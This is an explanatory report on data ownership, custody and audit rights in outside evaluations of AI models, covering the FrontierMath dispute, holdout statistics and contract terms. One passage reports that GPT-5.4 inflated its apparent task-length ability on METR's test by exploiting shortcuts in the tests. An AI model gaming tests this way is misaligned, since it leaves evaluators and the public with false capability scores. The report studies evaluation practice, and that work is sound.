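# Data ownership, custody and audit rights when outside evaluators test AI models

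## The parties, the records and the rights at stake

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their models before release and also let outside organisations test them. The outside testers mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into a computer network, or working for long stretches without supervision. Some testers are non-profit research groups, such as METR, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own. Others are companies, universities or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers use the findings when deciding on a release, and often summarise them in the "system card", a safety document they publish with the model.

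An outside evaluation leaves behind test questions, answer keys, logs of what the model did, scores, notes, a report and sometimes a room full of equipment. The people involved need to agree who owns each of these, who keeps it, who may see it and who may publish it. Few full contracts are public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators, and an outsider has to piece together the rest from evaluators' reports, published standards and the law. Much of the literature recommends terms that may not appear in any signed contract.

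### From agreement to report

An outside evaluation starts with an agreement about its purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, sorts these assessments by purpose. In confirmation, the evaluator checks tests the developer has already run. In robustness work, the evaluator applies its own methods. In supplementation, the evaluator provides expertise the developer's team lacks, for example in biosecurity. The purpose largely determines whose material is exposed. An evaluator doing confirmation reads the developer's files, while one doing robustness work may bring unpublished questions that lose their value if the developer trains a model on them.

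The records from this first step are a contract and, if the parties are careful, a test plan. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recommend that, before testing begins, the plan specify the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence needed. They also recommend that the evaluator document and justify every later change.

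The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. Access ranges from sending prompts and reading the replies ("black-box") to inspecting and retraining the model's internals ("white-box"), and evaluators often get only black-box access. Time is also short. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

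The records at this point are account logs, any documents the developer hands over, and an identifier for the exact model version. Without a credible identifier, a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

The evaluator then writes a protocol that fixes the test items, prompts and scoring. For tests that software can score, the fullest public account of this process is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one part of the questions and to keep another part, typically 20 to 30 per cent, for the run they will report. They should log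 the settings they tried and dropped, and keep full transcripts of the runs. If a second model does the marking, they should also keep a log of its judgements. They should record the model version, provider, code version and settings with the transcripts, which may otherwise be impossible to interpret later.

Scores computed from transcripts can be misleading. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4. At first, the model seemed able to finish tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, which they could not have learned from the scores alone. When METR excluded those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

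The last step is the report, and the developer usually reads a draft first. Under OpenAI's playbook, the report should cover the claim under test, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities and the checks on validity. A Canadian government page, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, emphasizes the purpose of the test, since readers need it to judge whether the design suits the question. Drafts, the developer's comments and any redactions are also records, though the public rarely sees them.

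### Who takes part, and what they sign

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes between first parties (developers testing their own models), second parties (contractors) and third parties, which it considers valuable partly because they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Evaluators of unreleased models don't fit neatly into these categories. OpenAI, for example, requires its outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements and offers them all direct payment or subsidised use of its models, though some decline. The company says this compensation does not depend on the results.

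The sponsor is whoever pays, which may be the developer, a government or a charity. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes charitable money as an unpredictable stopgap that is too small for the job, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. The form of support also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly under its control.

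Evaluators also hire subcontractors, such as a cloud company to store files, specialists to write questions, or a laboratory to run experiments. Duties of secrecy then have to extend to these subcontractors. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, written for suppliers in general, require a supplier to bind its own staff to confidentiality.

Government institutes run tests themselves and sometimes divide one test among several countries. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya running a model in that exercise. A party can supply much of a test's content without controlling the systems that produce its records.

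Several kinds of agreement bind these parties. A service contract sets out the evaluator's tasks and pay and can assign ownership of the results; in OpenAI's excerpts the evaluator appears as the "Supplier". A non-disclosure agreement, which may be a separate document or a clause in the contract, limits what the evaluator may reveal. A grant funder supports a purpose and does not normally buy the product, though it may ask for accounts, progress reports or open publication. A government research agreement lets a public institute and a developer work together without an ordinary sale, and public-records or secrecy law may apply to the institute's files. Details vary by funder and country.

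Computer-security testers use engagement letters and rules of engagement, which list in advance what they may touch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar terms for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with employee-like access. The agreement would cover access, security, independence and legal protection, and would specify whether the evaluator's notes should be stored, deleted or left with a neutral third party.

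### An invented study

In a hypothetical example, a developer has finished a model but not yet released it. A charitable funder gives an evaluator a grant to test whether the model helps novices with laboratory work. The evaluator hires a university laboratory, which recruits sixty people with no training and randomly assigns half to use the model and half to use internet search alone. Everyone attempts the same harmless procedures, chosen because they require some of the same skills as dangerous ones. The laboratory's staff grade the results. The developer supplies the model and the computing credits to run it, and the grant pays for an incubator and other equipment.

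Researchers call this a human uplift study. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes such studies from its guide, so the guide's list of records has no entry for participants. The study's files will still contain their identities, skills and mistakes.

The evaluator signs a service contract with the developer that includes a confidentiality clause, a grant with the funder, and a subcontract with the university. The participants sign consent forms. The funder and the developer have no agreement with each other. If the grant requires open publication and the service contract requires the developer's approval first, the evaluator may be unable to keep both promises, even though neither the funder nor the developer has broken one.

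### Five rights in one transcript

One transcript from the study contains the questions a novice asked the model during an afternoon, the model's answers and its written reasoning. Someone who asks whose transcript it is could mean any of five things.

Ownership is the legal power to decide who may use a thing and to transfer that power. The service contract could give ownership to the developer. A licence is limited permission to use what another party owns, and the evaluator could hold one for research. Custody is control of the file itself, which might be on the servers of a cloud company that the evaluator pays. Access is the ability to read or use the record for some purpose while permission lasts. The university's graders could have a login that expires when the study ends. An audit right is an enforceable right to examine the records behind a result, and the funder could write one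 into the grant.

Five different parties could each hold one of these rights in the same file, and some of the rights would be of little use without the others. For example, the funder's audit right binds the evaluator, who signed the grant, but not the developer. The funder cannot inspect the file if the developer, as owner, can forbid disclosure, or if the cloud company has already deleted it.

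The evaluator may not hold the only copy of the test records. When the model runs on the developer's computers, every prompt passes through them, and the developer may keep a copy. Parts of a transcript may also have different owners, since a test question may belong to whoever wrote it. The dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded, involved ownership of the questions. Ownership of the model's replies may change once the model is on sale. OpenAI's *Business Terms* assign output to the customer, so an evaluator with an ordinary account could own replies that a pre-release contract might have given to the developer.

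### What each party wants from the records

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to identify where an outside evaluation will run into difficulty. Let $P_D$ be the information the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ the information the evaluator requires from the developer. If the two sets overlap ($P_D \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$), there is a privacy problem. Let $P_E$ and $R_D$ be the same sets with the roles reversed. If $P_E \cap R_D$ is also non-empty, the problem is mutual.

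Developers have reason to guard model weights, training methods and the details of their safeguards, but an evaluator may need some of this information to interpret a result. The evaluator, in turn, wants to hide its questions and metrics from the developer. The developer may not want to read them, but it does want assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds. The obvious way to get that assurance is to monitor the evaluator's traffic, which contains the questions.

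The table applies the same thinking to the invented study, with the funder and the laboratory added.

| Record or asset | Developer | Evaluator | Charitable funder | University laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test material | See what the model faced; perhaps improve the model with it | Keep it secret and reuse it on later models | Let other evaluators benefit from it | Get credit for the procedures it designed |
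| Transcripts | Keep an unreleased model's replies from competitors; study its failures | Check and defend the scores; do further research | Know that somebody could verify the result | Compare the model's advice with what novices did |
| Participant data | Learn where the model made a difference | Estimate the size of the effect | See the study run ethically | Protect participants and meet ethics conditions |
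| Scores | Decide on release; put a bad number in context | Publish them whichever way they fall | Get a public answer for its money | Use them in an academic paper |
| Notes | Stop confidential details from leaving | Keep a candid working record | Have them available if a dispute arises | Show that staff followed the procedures |
| Report | Remove secrets and factual errors; limit damage to its reputation | Control the wording and conclusions | See it published promptly | Secure authorship and an accurate account of methods |
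| Laboratory equipment | Little direct interest | Use it in the next study | Keep it in charitable use | Keep it on its own benches |
| Computing credits | Confine them to the agreed tests | Have enough, with no withdrawal midway | Know how much the developer is contributing | Have a working model in every session |

Who owns, keeps or may publish any of the eight depends on what the parties can negotiate, because the set-up so far does not settle it.

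### Why the developer usually sets the terms

Most outside evaluations happen because the developer agreed to them. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away without penalty. This leaves the evaluator with very little bargaining power when it asks for access, information or privacy of its own. Kalkar and colleagues see the same imbalance whether the developer only gives the evaluator access or also pays it.

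*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a slower pressure on evaluators, who have to stay on good terms with a developer if they hope to test its next model, and so may avoid findings or disclosures that would put this at risk. This is an argument about incentives and does not document a case of a softened report. The pressure would exist even if the developer never asked for a deletion, and readers of the finished report would have trouble detecting its effect.

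Legal duties have begun to limit developers' freedom, but unevenly. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire a third party for an annual audit. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, at least when they can find them, but signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed as of January 2026. A California law of September 2026 creates an official designation for verification organisations but does not require developers to hire one. Even in Illinois, the developer hires the auditor, so it will probably keep considerable influence over the terms.

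Evaluators have some leverage. They can hold back their best questions, as the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark did when they tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept the fully private set off the company's servers. Developers also want the credibility that outsiders bring. According to Kalkar and colleagues, mounting public and political pressure led Anthropic and OpenAI to promise in September 2026 to host evaluators in their offices.

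Developers also have reasons for caution. The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, and only after showing that they can protect it. Bucknall and colleagues, who are mostly concerned for evaluators, partly agree. They say a badly drafted legal duty could reverse the imbalance in evaluators' favor and significantly compromise the model's security.

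## Who owns the test questions and answer keys

Test material exists before anyone runs a model, so its ownership is usually the first thing to settle. Ownership also affects how credible a score is, because a developer that has the questions and answers can train its model on them, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of ability. The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns FrontierMath, which the research institute Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money.

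### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presented hundreds of unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem would take a specialist hours or days, and none of the six models Epoch tried solved more than 2 per cent of the problems. Software marks the answers, which are large numbers or mathematical objects such as matrices, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. However, a model that had learned the answer key could score full marks without doing any mathematics.

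On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2 per cent of FrontierMath. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark the same day, in an acknowledgement added to its paper. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, contributing mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements covering the problems, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch would use their work. In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained publicly that contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

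Epoch AI then published the main terms of the deal in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would own those too, but would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores. It could not share questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so an outside mathematician who wanted to check the answer key would have needed OpenAI's consent.

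None of these published terms bans training. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material (quoted in Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

### What Epoch, OpenAI and the critics argued

Epoch explained that a benchmark of this quality is expensive to build. It approached several potential funders before settling on OpenAI, which also contributed technical expertise. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Besiroglu apologised and said Epoch should have pushed harder to be open, particularly with the mathematicians.

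He first put much of the blame on the contract. In a later statement, Epoch AI conceded that the agreement had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Some contributors heard about industry funding, but Epoch had no system for making sure that all of them did.

Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access to FrontierMath in training o3, but the company had not answered by the time he published. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1 at all. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test on held-out problems.

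Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, wanted OpenAI to disclose the business arrangement and any indirect use of the problems, such as generating similar ones for training. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected to the planned holdout. He argued that the 50 problems had to be solvable, so if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve them, OpenAI could pay mathematicians to do the same, perhaps even the people who wrote the problems. OpenAI's competitors could not do this, because Epoch could not show them the problem statements.

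Romer's point about the design is sound whether or not OpenAI ever paid for solutions. Solving 50 problems that each take a specialist hours or days would be a minor expense for a large developer. But he offered no evidence that OpenAI had done this, and his prediction that it would not let Epoch assess o3 independently proved too pessimistic. Epoch tested the released model in April 2025, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that it scored about 10 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent OpenAI had claimed.

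That difference is not good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of o3. It also used 180 problems while Epoch used 290, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and may have given the model more computing time or better supporting software. Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's runs and could not tell which of these differences mattered. Epoch's April score was also an overall figure, so it doesn't show whether o3 did better on the problems whose answers OpenAI had.

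A developer that owns a test can benefit without training on it, by running the test on many experimental models and keeping the methods that score best. Researchers call this hill-climbing. A mathematician who had written one of the problems commented on the 2025 post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI was probably doing this, at least indirectly. The mathematician gave no direct evidence, and McAleese's statement contradicts the suggestion for o1 and o3.

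A ban that mentions only "training" may not cover hill-climbing. A useful ban would need to cover the questions, the answers, close variants of either, and the use of scores to choose between versions of a model. A written ban would make a breach easier to prove in court, but an evaluator would still have trouble discovering one because it rarely sees a developer's training records. A holdout, a set of questions withheld from the developer, provides some evidence without those records.

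### What a holdout can detect

A holdout test compares a model's score on problems whose answers the developer has with its score on problems whose answers the developer doesn't have. If the model has learned answers from the first set, it should score higher on that set.

Suppose the developer has 250 problems with solutions and the evaluator withholds the solutions to another 50. The model solves 65 of the 250 (26 per cent) and 8 of the 50 (16 per cent). To see whether a ten-point gap is surprising, first pool the results, which gives an overall success rate of $p = 73/300 \approx 0.243$. The standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is then

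$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{50}\right)} \approx 0.066.$$

The gap of 0.10 is about 1.5 standard errors. If the model had no advantage on the shared problems, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 13 per cent of the time. Researchers usually look for a gap of about two standard errors before treating it as more than chance.

The calculation assumes that both sets are equally hard, which is justified if the holdout is chosen at random. A random draw can still produce a slightly harder set, but the standard error accounts for that. It does not account for an evaluator holding back its newest or most difficult problems, which could create a gap without any cheating. Similarly, an unusually easy holdout could hide a gap that cheating would otherwise produce.

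Fifty held-out problems are enough to catch crude memorisation. If the model had solved 150 of the 250 shared problems but only 8 of the 50 held-out ones, the gap would be nearly six standard errors. Modest help is much harder to detect. With 100 held-out problems and the original percentages, the gap would just reach two standard errors, but the sponsor would have to pay for another 50 problems or give up 50 more solutions.

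Some advantages would not show up in a holdout of any size. If a developer has the held-out problem statements and pays someone to solve them, as Romer feared, the model's scores on the shared and held-out problems both rise. Repeatedly tuning the model to score higher on the shared problems may also improve its mathematics in general, which would raise the held-out score too.

### The later holdouts

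Epoch went ahead with the holdout and negotiated a better one for harder problems. The original 300 problems became Tiers 1–3 of the benchmark, and Epoch made ten of them public. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, in 2026 OpenAI had the statements of all 290 remaining problems and the solutions to 237. Epoch had therefore withheld 53 solutions, slightly more than it had announced. Romer's objection still applies to those 53 problems, because OpenAI has their statements.

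Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025, has 50 research-level problems, two of them public. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the other 48, and Epoch withholds both for the remaining 20. OpenAI commissioned this expansion too, so it may well own all of Tier 4, but the published access figures do not establish that.

Withholding the problem statements largely answers Romer, but running a test exposes them. Epoch tested some models by typing Tier 4 problems into the ordinary web applications of OpenAI, Google and xAI, so each company's computers processed the statements, though Epoch kept the answers. How long the statements remain secret after that depends on what the company stores, so evaluators ask for zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and outputs. For data security, Epoch ran a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's servers.

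Epoch AI has published comparisons for three OpenAI models. The GPT-5 Pro figures come from its *FrontierMath Tier 4* and combine two runs. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
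| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Only the last row shows a possible advantage from access, and its ten-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Epoch AI considers neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI did not have. Epoch found no evidence in the GPT-5.2 Pro result that the model was over-fitted, or specially tuned, to the shared problems.

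This is a fair reading, but the Tier 4 results also cast some doubt on the assumption that the two sets of problems are equally difficult. GPT-5.2 Pro did better, not worse, on the held-out problems, by about 2.4 standard errors under the formula above. This could be chance, and the three models' results are not independent, since all three were tested on the same 48 problems. It could also mean that the 20 held-out problems are easier, in which case a real advantage on the other 28 might go unnoticed. Besiroglu and colleagues say that the 50 solutions withheld from the original set were chosen at random. Epoch's posts on the Tier 4 results give the split but do not explain how it was made.

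### Who could correct the answer key

At launch, a second review of a random sample suggested that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in the marking software and one in a problem statement, and adjusted the affected models' scores. In May, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and that human reviewers would check them.

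The revised benchmark appeared on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. OpenAI's exclusive access evidently did not guarantee it first place, although the result is little evidence of whether the access helped its models.

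Epoch corrected the problems and re-scored the models. It did not specify in its public account whether it needed OpenAI's agreement. As the owner, OpenAI would ordinarily have some say over changes, unless the contract gave Epoch editorial control. Contracts should cover approval of corrections in a separate clause, because a sponsor that can veto them could preserve an inflated score for its model.

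Secrecy probably helped the errors go unnoticed. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that even a public sample problem contained a nonsensical formula that nobody reported for about four months. Far fewer people could check the private problems. In the same discussion, Glazer wondered whether FrontierMath's privacy was worth the trouble it caused, and suggested that future projects might collect new problems, test every model on them immediately and then publish them.

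### When the evaluator keeps the answers

SecureBio, which tests whether AI models have dangerous biological knowledge and skills, publishes practices that leave the evaluator in control. They build on AEF-1, a standard that a group of evaluators wrote. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. For its other private tests, it does not give developers the solutions or other scoring information. It reports overall statistics rather than results for each task, so that a developer cannot identify the tasks its model failed and work on them.

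SecureBio also forbids developers to train on any part of its tests. It adds "canary strings", distinctive sequences of characters that make leaked material easier to find, and checks whether tasks have become public. It says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a developer broke the contract. These are SecureBio's own descriptions, and no outsider has published a check of them, but they are more specific than FrontierMath's verbal promise. The reference to contracts suggests that the training ban is in writing.

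A developer has reasons to dislike these terms. It may pay for a test and learn only that its model scored, say, 40 per cent. If several questions are faulty, as FrontierMath's experience suggests they might be, the developer has no way to find them. An independent specialist, bound to secrecy, could review the answer key on the developer's behalf, which would damage the test's credibility less than giving the developer the key.

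Developer ownership also has advantages. OpenAI's money made FrontierMath possible, and the company could study exactly where its models failed. Epoch kept the right to publish scores for every company's models, which matters more to the public than who formally owns the test. The weakness was that OpenAI owned the test and had exclusive access to most of the answers, with only an unwritten promise not to train on the material. A sponsor could own a test and still agree in writing not to see the answers until the evaluator retires it.

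Joint ownership does not settle who decides how the test is used, though it can seem a natural compromise, especially when the developer's staff help design the tasks. If either owner may act alone, the developer can train on the questions or give them to a contractor. If both must agree, the developer can block a correction or stop the evaluator from lending the test to someone else. The contract therefore has to assign each of these decisions to one party, after which joint ownership adds little.

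Epoch AI came closest to a shared arrangement in a later project, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, by sharing the right to publish solutions. The project is a set of unsolved research questions with programs, called verifiers, that can check proposed answers. Schmidt Sciences supported it with a charitable grant. Companies can pay to use the verifiers, and Epoch promises to offer access uniformly and give no one exclusive access. A company whose model finds a solution must notify Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and all three then have joint rights to publish it. Contributors remain free to work on their own problems.

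A test made of unsolved problems has no answer key to protect. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) publishes all 68 problems and the code for running the test. All of the problems were still unsolved in August 2026, so a model trained only on earlier material cannot have seen a solution. For later models, Epoch can drop any problem solved before the model's training data ends. This method works because software can check a new proof. Most safety tests have no such checker, so their makers still have to keep an answer key secret.

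### What contributors should know about the money

After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It has since disclosed that xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI says it signed no non-disclosure agreement for that test and publishes every result regardless of performance.

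A public promise of this sort is valuable, but contributors can rely on it more safely if it is also in the agreement they sign. The timing matters because a mathematician cannot take back a problem once the sponsor has read it. Knowing only that "an AI company" is paying may not be enough, because someone deciding whether to contribute would want to know which company it is, whether it will see the answers, and whether it may use them to improve its models. Some people would refuse if they knew this, and others might ask for more money, so both the sponsor and the evaluator have a motive to be vague.

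### The test material in the invented study

In the hypothetical uplift study, the evaluator could ask the university laboratory to sign over ownership of the procedures and the grading scheme. In return, the laboratory's staff would be credited as the designers and could publish the procedures once the evaluator retires them. Before they start, the staff would learn that the money comes from a charity and that the developer is supplying the model and computing credits.

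The developer would not receive the grading scheme. It could still work out much of the procedures, because participants will describe them to a model running on the developer's computers. The evaluator would therefore commission more procedures than the study needs and hold back a random selection to test a later model. The service contract would ban training on the material or using it to choose between versions of the model.

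The charity wants other evaluators to benefit, so the grant would require the evaluator to lend the procedures to qualified groups that accept the same secrecy terms. The evaluator could lend the procedures or correct a faulty one without the developer's approval, but it would record every change and tell anyone who had relied on the earlier scores.

These terms stop the developer from using the material to improve its model, as it wanted to. If the developer threatened to withdraw over this, the evaluator could offer to hand over procedures it no longer plans to use.

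## Who owns the results and transcripts

Test questions have human authors, so somebody can usually claim them as property, but nobody can own a bare score, and possibly nobody owns the model's replies. A contract can still control what the evaluator does with the scores and replies, so the parties negotiate over "work product", meaning whatever the evaluator creates under the contract.

### What the law protects

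Copyright lets the author of an original work control copying. It covers the wording of a report but not the facts in it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that the effort of collecting facts does not give the collector a copyright in them.

Trade-secret law can protect facts, but only if they have commercial value because they are secret and their holder takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. The holder can take legal action against people who obtain, use or disclose them improperly, but not against someone who works them out independently. The protection ends when the facts become public.

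The European Union also has a database right, which has no US equivalent. The maker of a database can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. In a 2004 case about horse-racing data, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that money spent creating the data does not count. An evaluator may therefore get no protection for its largest expense, running the model thousands of times. The right belongs to whoever takes the initiative and the financial risk, which excludes subcontractors, so a developer that commissions and pays for a test could have a better claim than the evaluator that ran it. Makers based outside the EU generally cannot claim the right.

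A contract can restrict the use of a record that none of these laws covers. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lets participants in its generative AI challenges use the data it supplies only for the challenge, "regardless of the origin or ownership". But a contract binds only the people who sign it. If an evaluator leaks a transcript to a journalist, the developer can sue the evaluator for breach of contract but would need copyright or trade-secret law to act against the journalist.

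### From scores to reports

A score is a fact about how a model performed, so copyright does not cover it. It is less clear whether copyright covers a collection of estimates that depend on expert judgement. A US appeals court held in 1994 that a publisher's used-car valuations were original enough for copyright, and an evaluator might make a similar argument for a table of risk ratings. An unreleased model's score could well be a trade secret until it is published, since competitors would like to know it.

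Different parts of a transcript can have different owners. The evaluator probably has copyright in long, original prompts, but not in short factual questions. If the model browsed the web during the test, the transcript also contains text that belongs to other people.

Ownership of the model's replies is the most uncertain. US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt does not usually give a person enough control over the reply to count as its author. EU law requires an author's "own intellectual creation", which a purely machine-written reply probably is not. The UK's 1988 copyright act, unusually, treats the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. That could be the developer that built the model or the evaluator that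 ran it. The UK government has consulted on abolishing this rule.

A company can only assign rights that exist, so a clause that assigns all transcripts to the developer may transfer very little copyright. The same applies to OpenAI's ordinary business terms, which assign a model's output to the customer. For most transcripts, the clauses on use and secrecy matter more than who formally owns them.

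Annotations are the judgements that people or other models attach to a transcript. Copyright can protect a marker's written explanation, but almost certainly not a bare "yes" or "no". An employer normally owns what its staff write, but freelance markers in the United States often keep their copyright unless they sign it over. An evaluator that doesn't get a signed transfer from them may be unable to assign the annotations to anyone else.

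The annotations are worth keeping with the transcripts because they can change a result considerably. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot that tested seven chatbot applications from five organisations. NIST (2025) counted 1,582 annotations by seven people across 508 conversations. Annotators said a chatbot had broken its rules in 185 of the 630 cases where they gave a definite answer (29 per cent). In a set of judgements that NIST labels "calibrated", they said so in 49 of 267 (18 per cent). The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole gap. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the individual annotations with the transcripts.

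Ownership is easiest to establish for analysis code because copyright covers software that people write, though parts written by an AI model raise the same doubt as the model's replies. An evaluator should be careful about assigning "all work product" to a developer if this includes improvements to tools it uses for every client, because it could then need that developer's permission to test another's model. The contract can avoid this by listing the evaluator's existing tools and leaving later improvements with the evaluator. Some of the code may already be open source, such as Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.

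Copyright covers the report's wording and charts. If the evaluator assigns that copyright to the developer, the evaluator may need permission to reprint its own report. Copyright alone would not stop the evaluator from describing the findings in new words, but a confidentiality clause could.

### What OpenAI's excerpts settle

In the excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, either the evaluator "retains" a right to use the work product it created or discovered, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, "as applicable". The evaluator may use the work product for research, academic publication, science and education, but not commercially. It must also keep OpenAI's confidential information secret and get the company's approval before publishing.

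An evaluator needs a licence back only if it has first given its rights away, so the phrase "as applicable" suggests that some of OpenAI's agreements assign the work product to the company and others do not. OpenAI has not published an assignment clause, but the text omitted before the licence-back sentence may contain one. The omitted text may also define "Supplier Work Product". The excerpts do not define it, so it is unclear whether the term covers all raw transcripts or only what the evaluator makes from them.

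The excerpts may not come from a single contract either. Two use the term "Supplier" for the evaluator, while the last refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", so it probably comes from a different form, perhaps one for academics. An evaluator could have signed either form, or a negotiated version of one, so the three excerpts combined may not match any signed agreement.

Even an evaluator that "retains" its right under this sentence might not own the work product in any useful sense, because it retains only a right of use, on the same conditions as under a licence back. Another excerpt forbids the evaluator to use confidential information, which includes its own work product, except to perform services for OpenAI. If both excerpts come from the same contract, the research permission is presumably a second exception, and any other use remains forbidden.

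### Assignment and retained ownership compared

Under an assignment, the evaluator transfers its rights in the records and then needs permission to use them. A licence back gives that permission in advance for certain purposes. An evaluator that retains ownership can use the records in any way that the law and the contract do not forbid. The table compares the two arrangements for uses an evaluator might want to make later, using OpenAI's published conditions for the licence back.

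| Later use | Assignment with a licence back | Retained ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse transcripts to improve a test | Yes for non-commercial research; doubtful if the test becomes a paid service | Yes, unless the contract restricts the use |
| Compare models from several developers | Yes for non-commercial research; doubtful for a paying client | Yes, within the secrecy terms of each developer's contract |
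| Hand the records to a successor organisation | Probably only with the developer's consent | Yes, if the successor accepts the same duties and the secrecy terms allow the transfer |

"Commercial" is hard to interpret here because many evaluators charge for their work. A non-profit evaluator might use transcripts from one developer's model to improve its test, then accept payment from a second developer to run it. Improving the test looks like research and running it for payment looks like commerce, even though the evaluator's use of the transcripts is the same. The excerpts do not define the term, so a cautious evaluator would ask OpenAI first, and OpenAI could refuse.

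If an evaluator has assigned "all analysis" to each of two developers and compares their models in one document, it has promised ownership of that document to both. Each contract could avoid this by limiting the assignment to records from that developer's own model.

The last row matters most for small evaluators, which may close, merge or lose their funding. US courts usually treat a non-exclusive copyright licence as personal to whoever received it, so an evaluator cannot transfer it without the owner's consent. The evaluator might therefore be unable to give the transcripts to a successor, even if it has written thorough handover instructions.

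A developer has legitimate reasons to want control of the transcripts and results. Transcripts from a strong unreleased model could help a competitor train its own, and the developer may also have paid for the evaluation. The contract could address the risk from competitors by forbidding the evaluator to train models on the transcripts or give them to a competitor. The developer would not need to own the evaluator's analysis as well.

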